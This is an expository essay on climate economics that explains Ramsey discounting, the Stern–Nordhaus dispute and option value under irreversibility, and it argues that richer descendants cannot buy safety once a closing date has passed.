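# Climate tipping points as a precedent for the claim that richer descendants cannot buy safety too late

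## The argument from richer descendants and the objection about order

In economics, discounting means giving a future cost or benefit less weight than the same cost or benefit today. Governments do it whenever they weigh a project that costs money now and brings benefits later. It matters most when the delay is long. Climate change is the standard case, because people alive now would pay to cut emissions and much of the benefit would go to people not yet born.

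One of the main reasons economists give for discounting is that future people will probably be richer. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, describes the received view that average consumption will keep rising despite climate change. If so, a sacrifice today benefits richer people at the expense of poorer ones, and it may be wiser to grow first and leave protection to people who can better afford it. Critics in the climate debate replied that some protection has to be in place before people become richer, because later spending cannot undo certain losses. The same debate is now happening over artificial intelligence, where some people expect far faster growth than the climate economists assumed.

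### The Ramsey rule

The usual formula for the discount rate goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, who published the work behind it in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

On the left, r is the rate at which the present value of an extra unit of consumption falls for each year it is delayed. Consumption here includes food and housing, and also things without a market price, such as clean air, as far as economists can estimate a price for them. At an r of 3 percent, it is worth giving up only about 5 pence today for a pound's worth of consumption a century from now.

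The rate of pure time preference, δ, is the yearly rate at which wellbeing itself loses weight merely because it comes later. If δ is above zero, a headache next century counts for less than an equally bad headache now, however rich or poor the sufferer is.

The growth rate, g, is the yearly growth of consumption per person. It is a matter of fact, though nobody knows it far in advance.

That leaves η, the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as a person gets richer. When someone's consumption rises by 1 percent, an extra pound becomes worth about η percent less to them. Greaves illustrates what a value of η implies with the economist Arthur Okun's "leaky bucket". Suppose we take £40,000 from someone who has £100,000 and give it to someone who has £20,000, but lose three-quarters of it on the way, so that only £10,000 arrives. Anyone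 who thinks the result is neither better nor worse than the starting point is using an η of about 1.2. Someone with a higher η would accept a larger loss. Resources that today's people set aside for richer descendants move in the opposite direction, from poorer to richer, so they have to grow along the way to be worth sending.

The rule follows from a short calculation. Imagine a planner who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, added up over time. Write u′(c) for the wellbeing that one more unit of consumption brings to a person who already consumes c, and Δ(t) for the weight the planner puts on wellbeing in year t, where today's weight is 1. An extra unit of consumption in year t is then worth

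R(t) = Δ(t) × u′(c at time t) / u′(c today)

units today. Two things make this number shrink as t increases. The weight Δ(t) falls at the rate δ. Meanwhile u′ falls because people are getting richer: consumption grows by g a year, each percent of growth takes about η percent off u′, and so u′ falls at the rate ηg. The sum of the two is r. Strictly, the calculation holds only for small changes around a given path of consumption, which is an awkward limit when the change in question is a catastrophe.

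The product ηg is growth discounting, and its effect grows quickly. If consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year, people are about 7.2 times richer after a century. With η = 1, an extra unit of consumption is then worth about 1/7 as much to them as it is to people today. With η = 2, the 7.2 is squared, and the unit is worth about 1/52 as much. Both fractions assume that δ is zero. A δ of 1 percent would divide each of them by a further 2.7.

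Rejecting δ leaves growth discounting, ηg, in place, though readers often take an attack on δ for an attack on discounting as a whole. Ramsey thought that wellbeing should count equally whenever it occurs. A planner who agrees with him and sets δ to zero can still discount consumption a century from now by a factor of 52. *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting* (Mintz-Woo 2021) reports that economists usually put δ between 0 and 1.5 percent and η between 0.5 and 4, so with ordinary growth η generally contributes more to r than δ does. If descendants turn out no richer than people today, g is zero and growth discounting vanishes, while δ stays the same. If they turn out poorer, ηg is negative, and an extra unit of consumption for them counts for more than one today, unless δ is large enough to cancel the difference.

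The philosopher Derek Parfit thought discounting by date indefensible, but in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981) he called the arguments from better-off successors good ones. He objected to economists using them to justify discounting by date. The reason for giving a future benefit less weight is that it will go to someone better off, so the weight should depend on the recipient's wealth rather than the date, and some successors may not be better off at all. The economist Cowen suggests explicit weights for how rich the recipients are.

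### Four premises

Growth discounting is only a way of weighting, but people use it to argue that we should do less now and leave the problem to richer descendants. Getting from the weighting to that advice takes four premises.

1. Descendants will be richer.
2. Extra consumption is worth less to people who are richer.
3. The loss in question is a loss of consumption, or at least some amount of lost consumption is a fair measure of it.
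4. Someone can still prevent or repair the loss once the wealth is there.

The first two premises enter the formula as g and η. Premise 3 makes ηg the right rate for the particular loss. A person with seven times today's income may hardly notice losing a hundred pounds, but it does not follow that they would mind losing a limb only a seventh as much as someone today would.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook because it appears nowhere in the Ramsey rule. The first three premises justify some discounting without it. If a flood that nobody can stop will one day ruin a warehouse, the loss will hurt a rich town less than a poor one, and growth discounting is right to treat it as smaller. But the first three premises don't show that descendants will use their wealth to deal with the problem, by buying or inventing whatever protection their ancestors left out. They can do so only if it is a problem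 they can still deal with.

### The sequencing objection

Someone who raises the sequencing objection denies premise 4. They can accept that descendants will be richer, and that a pound will mean less to them, and still hold that the safeguard had to be in place before the wealth that was supposed to pay for it existed. The label is new here, but climate and environmental economists have made the point under other names, most often "irreversibility". Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, wrote that if people destroy a unique asset like Amazonia, nobody can restore it, and that it is unclear how other goods could compensate later generations for the loss. They included current climate conditions among the things that can be lost in this way.

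That passage makes two claims. The first, that the loss is permanent, goes against premise 4. The second, that other goods may not make up for the loss, goes against premise 3. Two cases in *On Environmental Justice, Part I* show why it helps to keep these claims separate. In one, the people of 1900 can get a billion dollars' worth of metal by mining the Grand Canyon. In the other, the same metal lies under a small, unremarkable canyon whose modest beauty would otherwise have lasted a thousand years. The paper concludes that mining the Grand Canyon would have been wrong, but that mining the small canyon would have been permissible, given how poor people were in 1900 and how much richer their successors were likely to be.

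Yet the loss of the small canyon would be just as permanent, so permanence alone does not defeat the argument from richer descendants. The objection about order has force when the loss is also very large, or when money is a poor substitute for what was lost.

On a stronger form of the objection, premise 1 is also false. If the loss would wreck the economy, the descendants will not be rich after all, so their expected wealth is no reason to leave the safeguard out. The reasoning would be circular because the g in the formula comes from a world in which the disaster never happened.

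Kelleher and Wagner (2018) defend a mild version of this in *Ramsey discounting calls for subtracting climate damages from economic growth rates*. Analysts often use output growth to approximate consumption growth, but climate damage reduces what people can consume, and the gap between output and consumption widens over time. Using consumption growth, as the Ramsey rule requires, generally lowers the discount rate and so raises the estimated harm from each tonne of carbon dioxide.

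If damage cuts growth from 2 percent a year to 1 percent, people a century from now will be 2.7 times as rich as people today instead of 7.2 times. With η = 2, an extra unit of consumption is then worth about 1/7 as much to them as to people today, compared with 1/52 in the first calculation. If consumption shrinks by 1 percent a year for the whole century, then with η = 2 and δ = 0 an extra unit at the end of the century is worth more than seven units today, so the growth argument becomes an argument for saving.

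### The timing condition

Whether premise 4 holds in a given case depends on three quantities. The first is the date at which people are rich enough to pay for the remedy. The lead time is how long the remedy takes to work once someone starts paying for it. The closing date is the date after which no remedy can prevent the loss, even if the loss itself comes later. Later wealth can buy safety only if

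date of wealth + lead time ≤ closing date.

Suppose a town in a valley needs a dam that would cost £30 million. The town's income is £200 million a year and grows by 2 percent a year. The council does not want to spend more than a tenth of a year's income on the dam, so it waits 21 years, until income passes £300 million. Building takes another eight years, and the dam is ready in year 29. If a flood comes in year 40, the council was right to wait, because the town paid for the dam out of a larger income and nobody drowned. If the flood comes in year 25, the town's income is more than 50 percent higher than it was at the start, but the dam is only half built.

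The closing date in this example is roughly the day of the flood, but a closing date can come well before the loss. Suppose the builders can work in the gorge only in the dry season, and the last dry season before the flood ends in October. The closing date is then October, although the water does not arrive until May. Between October and May the town looks safe, but no amount of money will help it.

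Faster growth can make the council's plan work. At 4 percent a year, income passes £300 million in year 11 and the dam is ready in year 19, six years before a flood in year 25. This supports the growth argument, because growth brings forward the date at which people can afford protection. But growth may also bring the flood forward, so the outcome depends on which date moves further. If the town grows faster by clearing the forest above it, and the bare slopes bring the flood forward to year 15, the dam will still be finished too late.

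The town could borrow, build at once, and let its richer grandchildren repay the loan. The world as a whole has no outside lender, but it can do something similar by investing in dams instead of factories, so that descendants inherit more safety and less capital. This partly answers the complaint that the poor are paying for the rich. It does not justify waiting, because the work still has to start before the wealth arrives.

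The timing condition is necessary but not sufficient. A town that could afford the dam in time may fail to see the flood coming, or quarrel over the bill until it is too late. Parfit made a similar point about compensation. Suppose a policy will cause some children to be born with deformities, and a certain sum would adequately compensate each child. It is cheaper to guarantee that sum for a child born in twenty years than for one born next year, because the money can earn interest. At 5 percent, 38 cents set aside now will grow to a dollar in twenty years. This is a reason to worry less about the later child only if somebody sets the money aside. If nobody will, perhaps because nobody can tell which children the policy harmed, it doesn't matter that compensating them would be cheap.

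## What Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about

The best-known dispute over how much to spend on richer descendants began in late 2006, when the British government published the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*. The review, led by the economist Nicholas Stern, called for deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, starting at once. Most economists who had modelled the problem favoured a slower start, and the most prominent of them was William Nordhaus of Yale University, who had worked on it for three decades.

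Weitzman (2007) compared the two policies in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*. Stern wanted to hold greenhouse gases at about 550 parts per million, compared with about 430 at the time and 280 before the Industrial Revolution. This required cutting emissions by about 3 percent every year, which Stern estimated would cost 1 percent of world output. On the gradual paths that most modellers preferred, the concentration would be above 600 parts per million a century later. Expected warming by then would differ by only about half a degree (2°C against 2.5°C), but it would eventually level off near 3°C on Stern's path and go well beyond that on the gradual paths.

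Nordhaus called the gradual path a "climate-policy ramp", with modest cuts in the near term and sharp ones later. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), he backed a higher price on carbon emissions and judged Stern's results right in sign, if not in size.

Stern and Nordhaus both used integrated assessment models, which are computer models that combine the economy and the climate to weigh the costs and benefits of cutting emissions. Stern's team used PAGE, and Nordhaus used DICE, which he had built himself. The models differed in their climate science, but most of the gap between the two policies came from the values each man used in the Ramsey rule.

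### The two sets of values

Stern took δ = 0.1 percent, η = 1 and g = 1.3 percent, which makes r = 1.4 percent. In his fullest reply, published in 2007 in the same journal issue as Weitzman's review, Nordhaus took δ = 1.5 percent and η = 2. With consumption per person growing at about 2 percent a year, r comes to about 5.5 percent.

Stern chose his δ on ethical grounds. He thought the only good reason to give future wellbeing less weight was that future people might never exist, so he set δ at 0.1 percent a year to allow for human extinction. That rate implies a nearly 10 percent chance of extinction over a century. Heal (2008), in *Climate Economics*, accepted the principle but judged the risk small enough to ignore over the next two centuries, and favoured a δ of zero.

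Nordhaus argued that δ and η have to be chosen together to reproduce the return that investors actually get, because economists can observe the return on capital and the growth of consumption but not δ or η. Anyone who lowers one must therefore raise the other. With 2 percent growth and a 5.5 percent return, Nordhaus's own pair meets this requirement, as do δ = 3.5 percent with η = 1 and δ = 0 with η = 2.75.

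In that last pair of values, pure time preference is zero and r is entirely growth discounting. Nordhaus tried something close to this in DICE. Using Stern's δ and η raised the model's optimal carbon tax about tenfold, but when he kept Stern's δ and raised η to about 3, the tax fell almost to its original level. Nordhaus's gradual policy would therefore have survived even if Stern had won the argument about whether future people count equally.

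Heal points out that r matches the return on capital only in perfect markets, with no taxes and no externalities, which are costs that people impose on others without paying for them. Greenhouse gas emissions are an enormous externality, so this assumption fits climate change poorly. Starting from ethics has its own difficulties, and Millner and Heal (2021) concluded in *Choosing the Future* that neither approach is immune to criticism.

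### Losses "now and forever"

Stern estimated that unchecked climate change would be as bad as losing at least 5 percent of consumption every year, "now and forever". The estimate rose to 20 percent or more when he included damage to health and the environment, a climate more sensitive to greenhouse gases, and the heavier burden on poor countries.

Stern's team arrived at the "now and forever" figure by converting a very uneven stream of losses into a level one. They ran PAGE many times with different assumptions about the climate and averaged total wellbeing across the runs. Then they worked out what constant percentage cut in consumption, starting immediately and never ending, would leave people equally badly off. People often took the figure to mean that the world was about to lose a fifth of its income, but the loss in 2006 itself was roughly zero.

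Nordhaus analyzed one of Stern's more pessimistic scenarios, in which average losses were below 1 percent of output in 2050, 2.9 percent in 2100 and 13.8 percent in 2200. Stern's measure expressed these as a loss of 14.4 percent a year.

The low discount rate explains most of this. With η = 1, losing a given percentage of consumption reduces wellbeing by the same amount at any income, so the measure is roughly an average of the yearly percentage losses, with weights that shrink at the rate δ. At Stern's δ of 0.1 percent, the years after 2200 carry about 82 percent of the total weight. At 1.5 percent, they would carry about 5 percent. Stern's headline estimate therefore depends mainly on centuries that nobody can forecast. Nordhaus complained that the Review had taken some of its figures for damage in the distant future from one of his own studies, which had warned that projections beyond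 2100 were particularly unreliable.

### Growing first and paying later

Nordhaus used the growth argument in his 2007 review. On Stern's own growth forecast, average consumption per person would rise from about $10,000 a year to about $130,000 in two centuries, so Stern was asking poorer people to make sacrifices for much richer ones. With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth 169 times as much to someone consuming $10,000 a year as to someone consuming $130,000.

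Nordhaus also argued that the best returns available now come mostly from ordinary capital, such as factories and education, and from research, including research into low-carbon technology. He thought societies should invest in these first and cut emissions faster as they become richer. In *Accounting for well-being*, Dasgupta describes this idea as both fairer and more efficient, since it builds up the economy's productive base and diverts money to the climate later. He also notes that it rests on the explicit assumption that output per person will keep growing for a century even if nobody acts on climate change.

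Suppose avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $50 today. If people invest the $50 at 5.5 percent a year instead, their descendants will have about $727 after fifty years. The descendants will be better off if they can undo the harm from that tonne for less than $727.

Under premise 4, a bigger fund helps with protection only while protection can still be bought. Nordhaus acknowledged that the best timing of emissions cuts depends partly on how irreversible climate change and its damage are. Weitzman described such a limit. At the emission rates of 2007, greenhouse gases would reach 550 parts per million in about half a century, and after that the world would have essentially no hope of holding warming to 3°C. The deadline for meeting that target was therefore around 2057. At 2 percent annual growth, people would be about 2.7 times as rich by then, but their extra wealth would come too late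 to meet it.

The investment argument could still hold if descendants cannot undo the harm, because they would have the $727 and may prefer it to the climate they lost. Whether they do depends on premise 3, that some amount of lost consumption is a fair measure of the loss.

Heal questions whether today's poorer people have to lose anything. Drawing on the economist Duncan Foley, he argues that an economy with such a large externality is inefficient. Correcting the inefficiency could therefore, in principle, leave everyone better off if the gainers compensated the losers, though governments might not manage this.

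### Paying 1 percent to avoid 5 percent

Weitzman boiled the dispute down to one trade. Stern wanted the world to give up about 1 percent of output now and thereby avoid a loss of about 5 percent of output a century later. Since output grows at g while its value shrinks at r, the benefit for each unit of cost is

5 × e^(−100(r − g)), where r − g = δ + (η − 1)g.

With Stern's values, the benefits of the trade are 4.5 times its cost. Weitzman used values he guessed most economists would find reasonable, a "trio of twos" in which δ and g are 2 percent and η is 2. These give an r of 6 percent, and the benefits fall to about a tenth of the cost. The other rows below use the same formula with different values.

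| Values | δ | η | g | r | Benefit per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 4.5 |
| Stern with a higher η | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| The same with faster growth | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | 0.6 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 0.15 |
| Weitzman's trio of twos | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | 0.09 |

The third row keeps Stern's near-zero δ and still rejects his policy. Growth discounting is enough to reverse the verdict.

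Growth has no effect on the 4.5 in the first row, because with η = 1 the term (η − 1)g is zero. Richer descendants feel each lost pound less, but they also lose more pounds, since the damage is a fixed share of their income, and the two effects cancel. Weitzman thought this was "stacking the deck".

Weitzman also doubted Stern's estimates that the cuts would cost 1 percent of output and that the damage would be 5 percent. He suspected that the true cost was at least twice as high, and most other estimates of the damage lay between 0 and 3 percent. But even if the cost is 2 percent and the damage 3 percent, the benefits of the cuts are still about 1.4 times their cost at Stern's discount rate. The choice of rate matters far more, since a given loss a century away is worth about a hundred times as much today at Stern's 1.4 percent as it is at 6 percent. Weitzman nevertheless thought that Stern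 might be right for a different reason, which was that cutting emissions insures against ruin.

### The wrinkle

Nordhaus tested Stern's values on an imaginary case in which scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate system that will permanently reduce world consumption by 0.1 percent, starting in 2200. Under Stern's values, people today should give up 56 percent of one year's consumption, in a single payment, to remove it. The average person would live on $4,400 for a year instead of $10,000 so that people two centuries later could have $130,000 a year instead of $129,870.

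When η = 1, wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption, so losing 0.1 percent of consumption in any year lowers that year's wellbeing by about 0.001 units. Adding up these losses forever, with weights that shrink by 0.1 percent a year, gives 0.001 / 0.001, or one unit. The two-century delay reduces this to 0.82 units, the same amount a person loses by giving up 56 percent of one year's consumption. Half of the total comes from losses after about the year 2890.

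Raising η to 2 while keeping Stern's other values cuts the payment from $5,600 to about $43. Using Nordhaus's δ as well cuts it to about $1.30. Most people would find either sum easier to defend than $5,600, and most of the reduction comes from growth discounting.

If only money spent this year could remove the wrinkle, a condition Nordhaus did not impose, Premise 4 would fail completely, because people with $130,000 a year would have no way to pay to remove it. Even then, it is hard to see why this should oblige anyone to live on $4,400, since the loss would still be $130 a year to someone with $130,000.

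Irreversibility alone does not defeat growth discounting here, just as it did not in the case of the small canyon that people could mine in 1900. A critic could still deny premise 3, as Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson did in 2008, or point to a much larger loss. A wrinkle that took away 90 percent of consumption would leave people in 2200 with $13,000 a year, hardly more than people have now, so growth would give almost no reason to discount their loss.

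### How Stern's model treated catastrophe

Stern compared the possible disruption from climate change to the world wars and the depression of the 1930s, but the catastrophe in the PAGE model was milder. Once warming passed a threshold, on average 5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, a region had some chance of suddenly losing 5 to 20 percent of its output. Each further degree raised that chance by about 10 percentage points.

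People 13 times as rich as people today would still be more than 10 times as rich after losing 20 percent of their income. Weitzman found losses of up to 35 percent at the far end of the Review's range, which would still leave them about 8 times as rich. The formal model therefore never tested the strong form of the sequencing objection, in which the disaster destroys the wealth meant to pay for protection.

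Extinction entered only through δ, as a fixed yearly chance that no policy in the model could change. A higher chance of extinction raises δ, which leads the planner to spend less on the future. That makes sense for a meteor that nobody can deflect, but if spending could lower the chance of extinction, a greater danger would usually be a reason to spend more.

Stern based his case only partly on the PAGE model. The Review's more basic claim was that warming above about 3°C was too dangerous to risk. Weitzman complained that the Review used PAGE without committing to the model's results.

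### Dasgupta's objection and Stern's replies

The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta was unusual among Stern's critics because he largely accepted Stern's δ of 0.1 percent. He objected to η = 1, which he thought showed too little concern for inequality. A planner who uses that value will ask people to spend huge sums on later generations even if those generations will be much better off.

He imagined an economy in which investment earns 4 percent a year. On Stern's values (a pure time discount rate of 0.1 percent and η = 1), people there should save 97.5 percent of their income. Under the best plan, r equals the return on investment, so consumption grows at (4 − 0.1) / 1, or 3.9 percent a year. If capital is the only source of growth, people must reinvest 3.9 of every 4 units they produce. The actual saving rate in the UK was about 15 percent. Raising η to 2 lowers the ideal rate to 49 percent,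 and at η = 4 it is still 24 percent.

Dasgupta thought a higher η could favour either delay or faster action. Someone with a high η cares more about inequality, but also more about the risk of becoming very poor. If the worst climate outcomes are bad enough to outweigh expected growth, a higher η could justify spending more than Stern's 1 percent. He criticised the Review for not testing this. He also pointed out that the economist William Cline had used the same ethical values in a 1992 book. Cline knew that later generations would be much richer and still favoured aggressive cuts, though the benefits were only about 1.3 times the costs.

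Stern answered his critics in *The Economics of Climate Change*, a 2008 lecture to the American Economic Association, arguing that the absurd saving rate came from leaving out technical progress. This is a good reply, because if technology raises incomes by 1.3 percent a year and capital earns 30 percent of output, Stern's δ and η call for saving about 28 percent, which is high but not absurd.

He also argued that the same concern about inequality would justify much more redistribution today. If one person consumes five times as much as another, η = 2 makes an extra pound worth 25 times as much to the poorer one. Someone who holds that view should approve of taking a pound from the richer person even if 96 pence of it is lost before it reaches the poorer one. Few governments tax or give aid on that scale, and it is odd to care so much about inequality only when it is a reason to spend less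 on the climate.

Stern argued that market returns reflect choices people make for themselves over a few decades, and that no market records what a society thinks it owes to people a century away. His team eventually tested a higher η. Raising it from 1 to 2 cut their central estimate of the loss from about 10 percent of consumption to about 3 percent, still more than the 1 percent cost of acting. Weitzman thought the first version of these tests was halfhearted and took them as evidence that Stern's conclusions were fragile.

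### Discount rates since the dispute

Expert opinion falls between Stern's and Nordhaus's positions, somewhat closer to Stern's. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 specialists. The median recommendation for r was 2 percent, and 92 percent could accept some rate between 1 and 3 percent. In the 2023 version of Nordhaus's DICE model, which he developed with Lint Barrage, δ and η are now both close to Stern's values, but a separate risk premium brings r back to around 4 percent in the early decades.

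In 2003, the US government told federal agencies to use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. The Biden administration replaced these with 2 percent in November 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance.

The UK Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets r at 3.5 percent for short-term projects, made up of a δ of 0.5 percent, 2 percent for growth and 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe. The Treasury lowers the rate to 3 percent for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5 percent after that, and since 2018 it has ended the calculation at 125 years. A British appraisal would therefore leave out a loss that starts in 2200, like Nordhaus's wrinkle. The Treasury discounts health benefits at only 1.5 percent, because officials reasoned that a year of healthy life does not become less valuable as people grow richer.

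The Treasury commissioned an independent review of these rates, published in June 2026. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended raising η to 1.25, partly because the experts and officials they consulted thought 1 was too low, as Dasgupta had. Freeman and Groom also thought the 2 percent growth figure was too optimistic and reduced it to 1.5 percent. With adjustments for risk, their standard rate is 3 percent for the first thirty years. These recommendations are not Treasury policy.

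They proposed a much lower discount rate, starting at 1.5 percent, for what they call social insurance projects. The table shows how much that changes the present value of a £100 loss a century from now.

| Discount rate | Value today of a £100 loss in a century |
|---|---|
| US guidance, higher rate (7%) | £0.12 |
| Nordhaus (5.5%) | £0.47 |
| UK guidance (3.5%, falling to 2.5%) | £5.10 |
| US guidance, lower rate (3%) | £5.20 |
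| Freeman and Groom, standard (3%, falling to 2.25%) | £7.80 |
| Stern (1.4%) | £24.90 |
| Freeman and Groom, social insurance (1.5%, falling to 0.75%) | £33.90 |

For projects that protect society against a severe disaster and pay off most when the economy is doing worst, the proposed discount rates give the distant future more weight than Stern did. Freeman and Groom give pandemic preparedness as an example. Its benefits arrive when people have become poorer, so an extra pound is worth more to them than average growth would suggest.

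## Irreversible losses and the choice between acting now and waiting to learn

The losses from the small canyon and Nordhaus's wrinkle were both permanent, but permanence alone gave poorer people little reason to pay to benefit richer ones. In both cases, everyone knew from the start how large the loss would be. When the size of a loss is still unknown, permanence also matters because people cannot reverse the loss once they learn how large it is.

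A loss is irreversible if nothing anyone does later, at any price, can bring back the earlier state. A large loss can be reversible, as when people rebuild a city after an earthquake. Being irreversible is also different from being irreplaceable. No other painting can replace a stolen Vermeer, but the police may recover it. If someone melts down an ordinary coin, that coin is gone for good, though another will do just as well.

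The line between irreversible losses and slow ones is harder to draw. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far an effect fades once people stop causing it and how far they could undo it. Pindyck (2020), in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, estimates that carbon dioxide leaves the air at 0.25 to 0.5 percent a year. At those rates, half of today's emissions will still be there in 140 to 280 years. Whether people could remove them sooner depends on technology.

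### The value of waiting

Two papers from 1974 set out what irreversibility does to a decision under uncertainty: Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Suppose a mine would yield 10 now and 8 later, but there is an even chance that it will poison the valley for good, which would be a later loss of 30. The owners can open it now, or wait until they know whether it is harmful. Leaving discounting aside, the two choices are worth, on average:

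Going ahead now: 10 + 8 − (½ × 30) = 3

Waiting, then going ahead only if the mine is harmless: ½ × 8 = 4

The mine passes an ordinary appraisal because the 3 is greater than zero. The owners would still do better to wait, even though they would give up the first 10.

Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) distinguishes two measures of it, the value of learning to someone who has already waited and the net gain from waiting instead of acting now. For example, the owners of a mine might gain 3 by opening it immediately. If they have already waited, learning is worth 4 to them, because without it they would never open the mine (8 − 15 is less than zero). The net gain from waiting is only 1, because they gave up the 3 they could have had by going ahead.

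The argument for waiting depends on irreversibility, uncertainty and a chance to learn. If the owners could close the mine and clean up the valley at no cost, they would open it at once, take the 10, and continue only if it proved harmless. That plan would be worth 14. If they knew the loss would be 15, they would have nothing to learn and would go ahead. Even when all three conditions hold, going ahead can be worth more than waiting, as it would be if the mine yielded 12 now instead of 10, which would make going ahead worth 5.

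Growth discounting can also reverse the answer. Suppose people will be twice as rich by the later date, with η = 1 and δ = 0, so that each later unit counts for half. Going ahead is then worth 10 + 4 − 7.5 = 6.5, and waiting is worth only 2. Opening the mine is now better, even though the poisoning of the valley is just as permanent. A critic can restore the case for waiting by denying premise 3. If a poisoned valley is as bad for rich people as for poor ones, the loss of 30 keeps its full weight, and going ahead is worth −1.

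There are few estimates of how much option value matters in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Erwin Bulte and colleagues. They found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified protecting more of them, but this uncertainty mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the benefits to other countries. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have since applied similar reasoning to how quickly to adopt a risky new technology.

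### Carbon in the air and money in the ground

If emitting carbon is irreversible, option value is a reason to cut emissions now. But cutting emissions is also partly irreversible. A power company that scraps a coal plant and builds a wind farm cannot get its money back if warming turns out to be mild. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed the tension between emitting less in case the damage is permanent and investing less in pollution control in case the investment is wasted.

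In a two-period model, Kolstad found that whether to cut emissions now or wait depends on how fast greenhouse gases leave the air compared with how fast the equipment for cutting them wears out, and on how much good the cuts are likely to do. His other paper that year, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, used a version of Nordhaus's DICE model in which people gradually learn whether warming is a big problem or a small one. Only the sunk investment affected the result, so the prospect of learning was a reason to cut less at first. Kolstad also found that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one, because it makes it easier to change policy later.

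*Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2006) explains why carbon's long life can make no difference to today's decision. An irreversibility matters now only if it might stop people from doing something they will later want to do. People who emit too much this decade can usually make up for it by emitting less in the next. They get stuck only if they would need to emit less than nothing, which Pindyck in 2006 found "hard to imagine". Starting early still makes sense if deep cuts cost disproportionately more than shallow ones, because spreading the cuts over both decades is then cheaper than making them all in the second.

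Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* that the 1974 results do not automatically apply to the climate, although many economists had assumed they did. In 1980 Larry Epstein had worked out conditions under which the prospect of learning always justifies more caution, but even the simplest model of warming does not meet them. The Ulphs derived another such condition. When they put numbers into a climate model, the prospect of better information was usually a reason to cut emissions less now.

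*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable to caution and finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised. But the effect fails when people are very reluctant to let their consumption vary over time, which in the usual models means a high η. A high η also strengthens growth discounting, so someone who assumes a high η can have two reasons to delay emissions cuts.

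Sunk costs can make it better to wait even when an ordinary cost-benefit test favors acting. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) gives an example in which each ton of a pollutant in the air does $20 of harm a year, and ending emissions would cost an unrecoverable $2 billion. An ordinary test would approve the policy once the annual harm per ton reached $16. But that harm may rise or fall unpredictably, and with a volatility of 20 percent a year, it is best to wait until the harm reaches $32. Even if the pollutant never left the air, Pindyck's formula would put the threshold at about $21, so waiting would still be slightly better.

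That result depends a lot on the choice Pindyck gave his policymaker. Acting means committing to a permanent cut in emissions and its whole cost, while waiting a year adds only one more year of emissions. The choice is less stark if the policymaker can cut emissions in small steps, though in his model uncertainty still made the first cuts smaller.

The risk of catastrophe can change whether it is better to act now or wait. Pindyck's 2006 survey describes a model by Harry Clarke and William Reed in which a disaster can permanently reduce welfare to zero. In this model, the yearly risk of disaster is a reason to pollute less if it rises steeply with pollution, but a reason to pollute more if pollution doesn't affect it, because people may not be around to suffer the damage. Stern's model had treated extinction as a risk that pollution doesn't affect.

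### How much depends on the numbers

Pindyck's 2020 paper has a simple example with two decisions, 40 years apart. Each time, the world can spend 6 percent of GDP to cut its emissions from 10 units to 2, or spend nothing. There is an even chance that carbon will prove harmless. Otherwise the later loss, as a share of GDP, is 1 − 1/(1 + 0.03M), where M is the amount of carbon then in the air. People learn whether carbon is harmful just before the second decision, and they make the cut if it is.

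Cutting now is worthwhile if it reduces the expected later loss by more than 6 percent of GDP. Pindyck calculated the cases where half the carbon disappears over the 40 years and where none does. The other rows apply the same formula to different rates.

| Carbon gone after 40 years | Reduction in expected later loss (% of GDP) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 | Wait |
| 30% | 6.0 | Equal |
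| 18% | 6.8 | Cut now |
| 10% | 7.3 | Cut now |
| 0% | 7.9 | Cut now |

At the rates Pindyck gives for real carbon dioxide, between 10 and 18 percent would have left the air after 40 years, so the example slightly favours cutting emissions now. If the cut cost 8 percent of GDP, waiting would be about as good even if no carbon ever left the air.

The example also gives a percentage of GDP in 40 years the same weight as a percentage today, which is nearly right with Stern's values. With Nordhaus's values and consumption growing at 2 percent a year, even the 7.9 in the last row is worth only about 2 or 3 percent of GDP today, so waiting is better. People who discount heavily for growth can therefore know that carbon is permanent and still sensibly delay the cuts.

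Pindyck made up the costs and damages for illustration, and he concluded that nobody knows enough to say which irreversibility matters more in reality. He still thought that the chance of a catastrophe made early cuts valuable as insurance, and that uncertainty did not justify inaction.

Tol (2026) points out in *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling* that option value gives future people no special moral claim, and that poverty traps are irreversible too. If cutting emissions uses money that would have freed people from such a trap, either choice involves a permanent loss.

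### Warnings that come too late

Waiting to learn makes sense only if people can still use what they learn. This adds a date to the timing condition:

later of (date of wealth, date of warning) + lead time ≤ closing date.

The town in the valley might refuse to build its dam until engineers are sure that the river will flood. If the flood comes in year 40 and the dam takes eight years to build, the engineers must be sure by year 32 for the dam to be ready in time. If they become sure in year 33, the dam will be finished a year too late, even though the town has been rich enough to pay for it since year 21.

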